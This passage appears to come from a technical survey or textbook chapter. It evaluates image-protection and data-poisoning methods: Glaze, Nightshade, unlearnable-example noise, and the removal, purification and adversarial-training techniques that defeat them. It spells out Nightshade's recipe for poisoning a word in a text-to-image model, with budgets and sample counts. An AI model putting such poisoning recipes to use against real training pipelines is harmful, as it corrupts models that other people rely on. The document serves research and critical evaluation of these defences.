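Glaze, from a team at the University of Chicago, changes what the encoder extracts from a picture. It uses the idea behind feature collision, but the target is another version of the same artwork. If the target were an unrelated painting, much of the perturbation would go into changing objects and their positions. Glaze therefore has an image model redraw the artwork in a different style, such as that of Van Gogh, while keeping its content. It then minimises

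‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x′)‖² + α · max(LPIPS − p, 0)

where Φ is the encoder, x is the original artwork and x′ is the redrawn version. LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look to people by comparing their features in a neural network. The limit p is 0.05. A change that measures 0.04 costs nothing, while one that measures 0.06 adds 0.01α to the loss.

Glaze uses gradient descent without PGD's projection step, running the Adam optimiser for 500 steps with a penalty based on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference. PGD can enforce an ℓ∞ limit by clipping each pixel separately, but this doesn't work for an LPIPS limit because LPIPS depends on the whole picture through a network. The penalty discourages larger changes without strictly forbidding them.

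The two kinds of limit can allow quite different amounts of visible change. Anti-DreamBooth's perturbations had an average LPIPS of 0.21 at its default pixel budget, about four times Glaze's limit. Shan and colleagues describe a Glaze perturbation of 0.2 as clearly visible. The comparison is rough because Anti-DreamBooth's figure comes from photographs of faces and Glaze's from artworks, and the two teams may have calculated LPIPS differently.

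Shan and colleagues asked artists to judge Glaze because no formula defines an artistic style. The team fine-tuned models on work by 195 historical artists and four living ones, who supplied unpublished pieces. Survey participants saw four real works and four imitations at a time, then rated the protection on a five-point scale. The ratings covered the four living artists and nine of the historical ones, and at least ten people judged each imitation attempt.

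With Stable Diffusion, raters judged Glaze's protection successful or very successful 94.3% of the time for living artists and 93.3% for historical artists. For the living artists, the figure was 4.6% when the model had trained on unprotected work. When only a quarter of an artist's pictures had protection, 87.2% of ratings were still favourable. Glaze seems to tolerate clean pictures much better than Anti-DreamBooth, but the two were measured differently. A rater could count an ugly imitation or a partly changed style as a success, whereas the face measures score quality and likeness separately.

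Shan and colleagues recruited the raters through artists' networks that were campaigning against style copying, and the raters knew they were judging a protection tool. This could have made the ratings generous, but the low score without protection shows that the raters did not simply approve of everything.

More than 92% of 1,156 survey participants said they would post pictures altered at the 0.05 limit. About a third would accept a limit of 0.2, some because they worried more about losing control of their style than about losing quality.

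### Whether Glaze protects artists

IMPRESS, the first published method for removing Glaze's protection, appeared in 2023. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) replied that IMPRESS had little effect for artists who were not well represented in the model's original training data. They also objected to how the developers of IMPRESS had measured success.

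Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, designed a study to meet these objections. They tested Glaze, Anti-DreamBooth and Mist, another tool that targets the encoder, on five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures and used the model to generate pictures from ten prompts. Five paid online raters compared each result with one from a model trained on the unprotected originals. The score is how often raters preferred the picture from the model trained on protected work, so 50% means that the protection made no measurable difference and a score near zero means that it worked very well.

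These are the averages of the ratings for quality and style:

| Protection | No attempt to remove it | Best single kind of processing | Best of four methods for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 16.7% | 44.5% | 54.5% |
| Glaze 1.1.1 | 26.5% | 40.5% | 53.9% |
| Mist | 14.2% | 43.5% | 57.7% |

The most effective processing used existing tools and required no access to the model's weights. The unprotected originals still had a small advantage afterward. The last column overstates how completely the processing removed the protection, because the forger got four attempts and kept the one raters liked best, while the comparison model got only one.

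Glaze also did worse than expected before anyone tried to remove it. Hönig and colleagues calculated that the ratings in the Glaze paper imply a score of at most 10% on their scale. They traced the difference to the fine-tuning program, which the forger chooses and the artist can't control. They had used a common public program that copied styles better even from unprotected art, while the Glaze team's program apparently used an older version of Stable Diffusion than the Glaze paper reported.

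The new processing had similar success rates for contemporary artists (43.5%) and historical ones (42.2%), so the earlier objection about lesser-known artists did not apply to it. Results for individual artists varied widely, however. Imitation from protected pictures scored lowest for artists whom the model copied poorly even from clean pictures, so a low score did not always mean the protection was strong.

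Hönig and colleagues would have preferred artists as raters, but most of the artists they approached did not want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. Online raters may miss differences that matter to a painter, but their ratings may still be a fair test of commercial harm, since an artist's customers are often not artists either.

The more basic disagreement is about whether updates can solve the problem. Hönig and colleagues argue that an artist has to publish first, and a forger can then wait for a better method and apply it to the same files. Replacing a picture online does not change the copies people have already saved. Glaze 2.0 appeared after their main study, and in a smaller test on one artist's work it protected no better against the processing than the earlier version.

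The Glaze Project acknowledges that the attack had significant results on version 1.1 and says it used what it learned to make version 2.1 more resistant. In its direct reply, the team says that 2.1 protects better than earlier versions and that the attack's effect varies considerably between styles and artists. Hönig and colleagues accept that 2.1 targets their methods, but point out that older protected pictures remain vulnerable and that someone could design a new attack against 2.1.

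Both sides agree that the protection may not last. The Glaze paper warned that a future method could expose protected art, and Glaze is "not a permanent solution" according to the project's site, where it is presented as a way to help artists until laws catch up. Temporary protection is reasonable for new work whose value fades quickly, but it is a poor basis for publishing something an artist would otherwise have kept offline. The claim on the site that adding noise, resizing or compressing a picture does not break Glaze is too reassuring, given the processing attack described further down the same page.

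The Glaze team keeps its code private to make adaptive attacks harder. This may delay attackers, but it also hinders independent testing. Hönig and colleagues had to run the Windows program without seeing how it worked.

### Poisoning a word

Glaze is meant to stop a forger who fine-tunes a model on one artist's work. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) instead aims to damage a general model for all its users by changing what it associates with a word. For example, a model trained on poisoned pictures of dogs is meant to draw a cat when someone asks for a dog.

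A poisoner who targets the word "dog" has to outweigh only the clean pictures of dogs in the training set. Even in a large set, each word appears in only a small part of the captions. In LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of the nouns occur in fewer than 0.04% of captions.

The method starts with real dog pictures whose captions are closely tied to the word "dog". The poisoner asks an image generator for "a photo of cat" and uses the results as targets. Each dog picture then gets a perturbation that moves its features towards those of a generated cat:

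‖F(x + δ) − F(xᵃ)‖² + α · max(LPIPS − p, 0)

Here F is the image encoder and xᵃ is the generated cat. The limit p is 0.07, slightly looser than Glaze's, and the optimiser is again Adam, run for 500 steps. The picture still looks like a dog and has a correct caption. Typical generated cats resemble one another more than assorted photographs of cats do, so the poisoned pictures push the model in a consistent direction.

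Shan and colleagues poisoned four models. They trained one from scratch on a million pictures and updated three existing models, including Stable Diffusion XL, with 100,000 new pictures each. To measure success, they generated 1,000 pictures for each poisoned word and used a separate classifier to check whether each one showed what the word names. In a user study, 185 people rated how well pictures matched their prompts.

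Fifty poisoned pictures per word gave success rates of 70–80%, and 200 gave more than 84% on all four models. Attacks using pictures with wrong captions, such as cats labelled "dog", needed 500 to 1,000 pictures. Attacks using Glaze perturbations needed about 800, so a tool that disrupts fine-tuning on one artist's work is not necessarily good at poisoning a general model.

The attack also affected related words, so a user can't avoid the damage to "dog" just by asking for a "puppy". With 100 poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded on 76% of pictures generated for the words closest in meaning to the target, but only 5% for distant ones. Poisons made using one model also worked on others, with success rates of at least 72%.

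These small numbers depend on the size of the training run. About 0.1% of LAION-Aesthetic captions contain "dog", so an update of 100,000 similar pictures would include only about 100 clean pictures of dogs, and 100 poisoned ones would equal that number. Poisoning a word in the model trained from scratch took about 2% as many poisoned pictures as there were clean pictures related to the word. If that ratio held for all 600 million pictures in LAION-Aesthetic, poisoning "dog" would take at least 12,000 pictures, and counting related words such as "puppy" would raise the number.

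After Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 words with 100 pictures each, Stable Diffusion XL drew badly even for unrelated prompts. The 25,000 poisoned pictures were mixed with 100,000 clean ones, so they made up a fifth of the data used to update the model. Many independent poisoners can therefore damage a whole model together, but they would need to supply a far larger share of its data than a few artists could.

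The Glaze Project's *Nightshade Software User Guide* tells artists to choose a single word for the picture's main subject and put it in the caption or nearby text. A stronger setting increases the poison's effect but makes the changes to the picture more visible. The guide also advises against announcing that a picture is poisoned, because a company could then filter it out.

Artists would still benefit if companies filtered out pictures poisoned with Nightshade because, as Shan and colleagues point out, those pictures would stay out of training. They tested several ways to detect poisoned pictures, and none worked well. Two filters they examined in detail found fewer than half of the poisoned pictures while flagging 10% of clean ones.

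### Detection and newer attacks

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that detects protected pictures and removes the perturbation. The University of Cambridge, where Foerster is a doctoral student, reports that the method detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy. A company with such a method could clean protected pictures and train on them, instead of discarding them or training on poisoned data. The LightShed project shares its code only on request and for research.

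Removing a picture's protection may no longer require a specially designed method. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general-purpose models for altering pictures can defeat existing protections, and warns that the problem could grow as these models improve. The researchers informed the developers of the affected tools.

In September 2026, the Glaze Project's *Glaze and Nightshade* page offered Glaze 2.2 for Windows. The page advertised 2.2's support for newer graphics cards and still presented 2.1 as the update that resists a new attack, but neither description addressed LightShed.

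### Use and effects on commercial models

Artists adopted the tools quickly. Shan and colleagues counted 740,000 downloads of Glaze by June 2023, three months after its release, and Claire Fu of the University of Chicago later reported 3.75 million. Nightshade had 250,000 downloads in its first five days. By June 2025, the two programs had almost nine million downloads combined, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say*. That total is more than a year old, and download counts don't measure how many artists still use the tools or how many protected pictures are online.

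Protecting pictures can be slow. Shan and colleagues found that Glaze took 1.2 minutes per picture on a powerful graphics card, but an artist told Scientific American that protecting one image can take hours. She runs Nightshade and then Glaze on each piece, and considers the visible marks they leave a "necessary sacrifice".

Two tests did show effects on commercial services. Le and colleagues report that Anti-DreamBooth disrupted pictures from Astria, a service that fine-tunes models on customers' photographs. Shan and colleagues uploaded Glaze-protected work to a similar service, scenario.gg, and artists rated the protection successful in at least 92% of their ratings. The researchers chose the training pictures in both tests, which date from 2023, before the stronger removal methods appeared.

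The evidence for Nightshade comes from models that its developers trained or updated. None of the studies above reports that it has damaged a company's model trained on pictures collected from the web. Such damage would be hard to trace from outside, since companies rarely disclose their training data or how they filter it. Shawn Shan, who led the work on both tools, told The Markup in *Meet Nightshade a Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI* (2023) that Nightshade is meant to give companies a reason to work with artists instead of taking their pictures. The risk of poison could influence a company even if no attack succeeds, but only while removing the poison costs more than paying for clean pictures.

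## Testing whether poisoned or protected data keep their effect

Someone who publishes protected pictures chooses the perturbations once, but anyone who downloads the pictures can train on them years later with whatever methods exist by then. Huang and colleagues assume in their threat model that the protector can't change the pictures after release or influence training.

In an evasion attack, the attacker acts after the developer has fixed the network, whereas learners can choose how to train after the data are published. A protection therefore needs testing against learners who know about it and try to get around it. The drop in accuracy it causes for today's learners is an upper limit on its lasting effect, because a better training method may reduce that drop.

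Protected photographs of faces have the same problem as protected art, because a company can keep a copy until it finds a method that defeats the protection. A saboteur has an easier task, because the poison only has to work in one victim's next training run.

### Comparing with the clean part alone

Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after protecting 80% of the training images with per-image error-minimising noise. It scored 86.85%, about eight points below the 94.95% of a network trained on all the images without noise. A network trained on only the 20% left clean scored 84.30%, so adding the protected images raised accuracy by 2.55 points.

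A test on mixed data therefore needs two baselines, the clean part alone and the whole dataset without protection. The first shows whether the altered images help or harm the learner. The second shows how much they would have helped if nobody had altered them. These are results for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255:

| Perturbations | Altered share | Clean part alone | Mixture | All clean | Share of the possible gain |
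|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising (Huang and colleagues) | 40% | 92.56% | 93.10% | 94.95% | 23% |
| Same | 60% | 89.77% | 91.90% | 94.95% | 41% |
| Same | 80% | 84.30% | 86.85% | 94.95% | 24% |
| Error-minimising (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) | 50% | 91.16% | 92.51% | 95.12% | 34% |
| Error-maximising (Fowl and colleagues) | 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 94.56% | −13% |
| Same | 80% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 94.56% | 5% |
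| Same | 90% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 94.56% | 25% |

The last column divides the gain from adding the altered images by the gain from adding their clean versions. In six of the seven rows, the altered images still helped a little, but less than half as much as their clean versions. Huang and colleagues conclude that protected images do not contribute to training, which slightly overstates the result. A few clean images do not cancel the protection, however. The network scores well mainly because it learns from the clean images, and the protected ones add much less than they would without the protection.

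Fowl and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet. Adding poisoned images to a clean tenth of the dataset raised accuracy from 45.18% to 47.81%, while adding them to a clean half lowered it from 62.79% to 61.20%. None of these perturbations makes the mixture clearly worse than the clean part alone, which is what a saboteur needs. Someone protecting data may need only that the mixture does no better.

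### One person's pictures

When a person protects only their own photographs, overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether the protection works. A better measure is accuracy on clean pictures of the protected person or class. When Huang and colleagues protected only the bird images in CIFAR-10, networks misclassified many clean bird images, and almost all of them when the noise was per-class. Accuracy on the other nine classes barely changed.

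This experiment assumes that the learner has no clean pictures of birds. In their 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise added to 90% of the pictures in each class and the other 10% left clean. The network recognised 76.99% of the clean originals of the first class's protected pictures. When the researchers removed those protected pictures and retrained the network, it recognised 72.70% of the originals.

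Removing the protected pictures lowered this accuracy by between 2 and 10 points for seven of the eight classes reported, so the network had probably learned something from them about what they showed. Some of the drop may have occurred because the removal left the affected class with far fewer training images than the others.

### Poisons designed for mixed data

If a poisoner expects the learner to have clean images, the obvious approach is to include some clean images in the inner training problem and maximise the trained network's loss on others. Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, report that this works poorly. They suggest that this is because training lowers the loss on clean images while the poisoner is trying to raise it.

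Their own method, the Parameter Matching Attack, gives the poisoner a set of bad weights to aim for. It trains two networks side by side:

1. The first network trains on clean images together with the owner's images, which carry random wrong labels.
2. The second trains on the same clean images together with the owner's perturbed images, which carry their correct labels.
3. After each training step, projected gradient steps adjust the perturbations to bring the second network's weights closer to the first's.

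The owner needs only clean images of the same kind as the learner's, not the learner's own. The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 for different budgets and shares of poisoned data. The last row repeats Huang and colleagues' results for the clean part alone, because Yu and Sakuma give only one clean accuracy, 94.2%, for all the mixtures.

| Budget | 20% poisoned | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
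| 8/255 | 93.5% | 92.3% | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| 16/255 | 92.7% | 91.1% | 83.9% | 78.0% |
| 25/255 | 88.4% | 72.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% |
| Clean part alone | 93.75% | 92.56% | 89.77% | 84.30% |

The two studies trained their networks differently, so small differences between the rows mean little. At 8/255 the attack seems to do no harm, and with 80% of the data poisoned the altered images probably helped. At 25/255 it does serious harm once 40% of the data is poisoned. Seven earlier methods left accuracy between 86.4% and 93.8% when they poisoned 80% of the data, six of them with the same 25/255 budget. That budget lets a pixel value of 128 move to any value between 103 and 153, and changes of this size are often visible.

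A learner who knows about this attack can avoid it by finding the poisoned source and training on the rest. Yu and Sakuma trained a separate network on each source of data and measured its accuracy on clean images. A network trained only on the poisoned source scored about 19%, so they could identify that source every time. Discarding it defeats a saboteur, but still serves an owner who wanted to keep the pictures out of training.

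Zhang and colleagues designed noise in 2025 to raise the Bayes error. It does more harm at the usual budget, lowering accuracy by more than 21 points when half the images carry it. The same check should expose this noise, because a network trained only on the protected images does badly. The learner could then discard those images and get the accuracy of training on the clean half alone.

### Learners who change their training

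Even a learner with no clean training images can try training differently. Fowl and colleagues tested several remedies against their class-targeted poisons, with the whole of CIFAR-10 perturbed at 8/255:

| Training method | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the poisons | 7.25% |
| Random noise added to the images | 6.55% |
| Cutout (blanks out part of each image) | 8.11% |
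| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another) | 10.09% |
| Gaussian blurring | 11.94% |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images and their labels) | 15.86% |
| Differentially private training | 24.61% |
| Adversarial training | 83.01% |
| Ordinary training on clean images | 94.56% |

Differentially private training, which limits each image's effect on the weights, worked better against gradient matching, where only a small share of the images were poisoned. When every image contains misleading features, the images all push the weights in a consistent way, and limiting each one separately does not remove their combined effect.

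Error-minimising noise was less resistant to ordinary augmentation. Huang and colleagues tried four kinds of augmentation on fully protected CIFAR-10, and the most effective raised accuracy from about 20% to 58.51%. With ten classes, that accuracy means the network learned a good deal, although they describe the noise as fairly robust to augmentation.

Stopping training early can also weaken the protection. In another experiment, the researchers added protected ships from CIFAR-10 to the clean images of CIFAR-100. The network recognised about 60% of clean ships early in training but lost this ability later. A test should therefore report the highest accuracy during training as well as the final accuracy.

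### Why adversarial training works

Adversarial training was the only remedy in the table that restored most of the accuracy. Fowl and colleagues cite a 2021 paper in which Lue Tao and others argued that adversarial training should defend against this kind of poisoning. The reason is that a trainer whose budget is at least as large as the perturbation's can undo the perturbation, which also limits robust error-minimising noise.

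If x is a clean image and x′ the poisoned version, the worst loss that such a trainer considers around x′ can't be lower than the loss on x:

max over δ of L(θ, x′ + δ, y) ≥ L(θ, x, y)

Averaging both sides over the training set gives the bound. If the trainer brings the average worst-case loss on the poisoned images down to 0.5, the average loss on their clean originals is at most 0.5, even though the trainer has never seen those originals.

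In the earlier example with shape and texture, the clean dog was (1, 0.1), the poisoned dog was (0.8, −0.1) and the budget was 0.2. Ordinary training on the poisons could produce the score s − 20u, which gives the poisoned dog 2.8 and a loss of only 0.06. Adversarial training with the same budget moves the poisoned dog to (0.6, 0.1), where the score is −1.4 and the loss is 1.62. The clean dog's loss under this score is 1.31, which is below 1.62, as the bound requires. The higher loss on the poisoned dog pushes adversarial training away from this score, which ordinary training could keep because its loss was already low.

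The bound covers only the clean originals of the training images, so the network still has to generalise to new ones. PGD may also miss the worst perturbation, in which case the measured loss understates the worst-case loss and guarantees nothing. The bound is useful only if the network can reach a low worst-case loss, which is difficult on large datasets.

The guarantee doesn't apply when the protector uses a larger budget than the trainer. This may be why adversarial training did little against the Parameter Matching Attack at 25/255. With 80% of the data poisoned, it raised accuracy only from 60.2% to 63.4%, and with all of it poisoned, from 19.4% to 44.9%. But a larger budget doesn't ensure that the protection will work, as Huang and colleagues' earlier test with error-minimising noise at 24/255 showed.

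### What the remedy costs

Adversarial training takes longer than ordinary training and can sharply lower accuracy on large datasets. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.13% to 47.91% when the model was trained this way on clean images, and they expect poisoned images to lower it further. Someone training on ImageNet-sized data might therefore decide against this remedy. The loss of accuracy is much smaller on CIFAR-10.

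The fair comparison for the table's 83.01% is the 87.16% that adversarial training on clean data gave in Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test. The difference is only about four points, so most of the gap between 83.01% and 94.56% comes from the training method rather than the poison.

Adversarial training on images protected with Zhang and colleagues' Bayes-error noise reached 74.5% accuracy. They compare this with ordinary training on clean images, which did 21.5 points better, and call the network trained on protected images largely unusable. Adversarial training on clean images is a more suitable comparison, and relative to that the noise lowered accuracy by roughly 13 points. This remaining effect is still larger than that of Fowl and colleagues' poisons, though the two studies trained their networks differently.

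### Compression and purification

A learner can also process the pictures before training, for example by converting them to greyscale. This combines each pixel's red, green and blue values into one, with weights of about 0.30, 0.59 and 0.11. How much noise the conversion removes depends on how the noise changes the three values. If it changes them by +8, −8 and +8, the grey value changes by only about −1.4. If it changes all three by +8, the grey value also changes by 8, and the conversion removes none of the noise.

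JPEG compression stores fine detail less precisely than broad areas of light and dark. Wang and colleagues measured several kinds of protective noise in a study of pretrained networks and found it relatively strong at middle and high spatial frequencies, whereas natural images concentrate their energy at low ones. Compression can therefore remove much of the noise while leaving the subject recognisable. Methods like this take little computation, but Wang and colleagues note that their effectiveness varies considerably with the kind of noise.

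Protectors have responded with noise designed to survive processing. Zhang and colleagues list GrayAugs for greyscale conversion, Segue for JPEG compression and SEM for random changes to the pixels. A protector can include a known operation in the PGD loop, much as poisoners already include random crops and flips, but can't include one invented after the pictures are online.

Purification uses a generative model. AVATAR, one of the methods that Wang and colleagues describe, adapts DiffPure, a diffusion-based defence, to training pictures. It adds enough noise to mask the faint perturbation, then uses the diffusion model to restore a natural-looking picture. Another method, D-VAE, separates the perturbation from the rest of the picture by passing it through a network that can carry only a limited amount of information. Both methods need a more complex model and additional data.

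Purification had a poor record against evasion attacks. PixelDefend, for example, failed once attackers took its cleaning step into account. That failure is weaker evidence against purifying published training data, because a protector can't revise pictures that are already published to defeat a new purifier. The learner also needs to clean each picture only once, before training starts.

### Other architectures

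Most of the tests so far used convolutional networks. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. They applied six kinds of noise to CIFAR-10 and 100 classes of ImageNet. These included TUE, a version of error-minimising noise intended to transfer between training methods, and the one-pixel shortcut, which makes large changes to very few pixels in each image.

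| Noise on the training images | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ViT-Tiny | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.50% | 77.57% | 63.42% | 37.52% |
| Error-minimising, per image | 20.61% | 25.37% | 17.70% | 19.42% |
| Error-minimising, per class | 13.27% | 23.41% | 47.26% | 29.64% |
| Error-maximising | 9.10% | 35.13% | 6.38% | 17.80% |
| TUE | 10.07% | 35.09% | 56.16% | 31.46% |
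| Provably unlearnable | 10.02% | about 75% | 14.52% | 16.90% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 32.88% | 22.93% | 56.86% | 30.14% |

The provably unlearnable noise on CIFAR-10 is the clearest example of protection that fails on a different architecture. It lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy to chance but barely lowered the transformer's. This doesn't contradict the noise's certificate, which doesn't cover other architectures.

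Per-class error-minimising noise also protected ImageNet data much less well in the survey than in Huang and colleagues' test. The survey's network reached 47.26% accuracy, while Huang and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached only 2.70%. The survey used less of the ImageNet data and randomly altered the images' colours during training. It also found that the noise must cover enough ImageNet images to protect them well. Whatever caused the gap, one good result was not enough to establish that the protection would work on ImageNet.

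### Pretrained and self-supervised networks

Models trained on limited data usually start from pretrained weights. Keeping some pretrained layers fixed during training weakens protective noise, but how much depends heavily on which layers are fixed. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images protected with autoregressive noise. Accuracy was 12.41% when the last two of the network's four blocks were fixed and 79.27% when the first two were. Clean images gave 90.54% with the first two blocks fixed, so fixing the early blocks removed most of the protection.

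They traced this to how the early layers respond to the noise. In a network trained from scratch on protected images, the noise has a growing effect from layer to layer. In a pretrained network with fixed early layers, those layers produced almost identical features for a clean picture and its protected version, with a cosine similarity above 0.98, so the later layers receive little noise to learn from.

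With the first two blocks fixed, noise generated using the same pretrained weights the learner started from held accuracy to about 28%. When the learner started from other pretrained weights, accuracy was 45% or higher. The protector would therefore have to guess which weights a learner will download, perhaps years later.

In self-supervised learning, the network learns its features without labels. The perturbations in most of these studies work by linking a pattern to a label, and training without labels doesn't directly reward that link. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists methods designed specifically for contrastive learning, a common form of self-supervised learning. Success against a classifier trained with labels should not count as evidence of protection against self-supervised learning, or against face verification, which can work without training on the protected person's pictures.

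### Recovering accuracy by changing the weights

A network with low accuracy on clean images may need only a small correction. Zhang and colleagues test this with a recovery attack, which applies projected gradient descent to the weights. Each step lowers the loss on clean images, and the projection then keeps the weights within a fixed ℓ2 distance η of where they started:

θₜ₊₁ = Π( θₜ − α · ∇θ L(θₜ, x, y) )

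They used a tenth of the clean training set and attacked ResNet-18 networks trained on the six kinds of noise in the table above. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy rose substantially as η grew, especially for networks trained on error-maximising poisons. On ImageNet, TUE and the one-pixel shortcut seemed more resistant to recovery, but those networks already had fairly high accuracy, so there was less to recover. The survey calls this kind of protection shallow.

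This test also needs a baseline trained only on the clean images. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the attack, needed 5–10% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images to recover accuracy to nearly 80%. But Fowl and colleagues got 82.30% by training a new network on only a clean tenth of CIFAR-10. The clean images could therefore account for all of the recovered accuracy, so that accuracy alone doesn't show that the first network had learned anything from the protected images.

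The limit on how far the weights may move strengthens the evidence, but a control would make it clearer. A tester could start from random weights, or from a network trained on unrelated images, and let the weights move the same distance. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used a random control when they retrained only the last layer, and their results agree with the survey's finding that error-maximising poisons allow especially strong recovery.

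An owner who discovers the misuse may instead demand that the company delete the pictures' influence from its model. Deletion methods that adjust an existing network can make it better at recognising the clean originals. In the survey's CIFAR-10 test, one class contained protected pictures, and a network recognised 85.93% of their clean originals. Fine-tuning intended to make it forget those pictures raised this to 89.16% at one learning rate, while retraining without them lowered it to 83.88%. An owner who relies on deletion as a backup therefore has reason to ask for the accuracy on clean originals before and after deletion.

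### Questions for a claim of poisoning or protection

1. What accuracy does the learner get from the clean part alone, and from the whole dataset without any perturbations?
2. If only some people or classes have protection, what is the accuracy on clean pictures of them, and how does it change when the learner has a few clean examples?
3. Can the learner identify the altered data by training on each source separately, and would discarding them count as success or failure?
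4. Did the testers try adversarial training with a budget at least as large as the perturbation's, and compare it with adversarial training on clean data?
5. Did they try early stopping, compression and purification, chosen with knowledge of how the perturbations work?
6. Does the effect survive a transformer, a pretrained network with fixed early layers, and training without labels?
7. If a few clean images restore the accuracy, how much would those images achieve without the altered data?
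8. How long does the effect have to last, and has anyone tested the original files against methods that appeared after their release?
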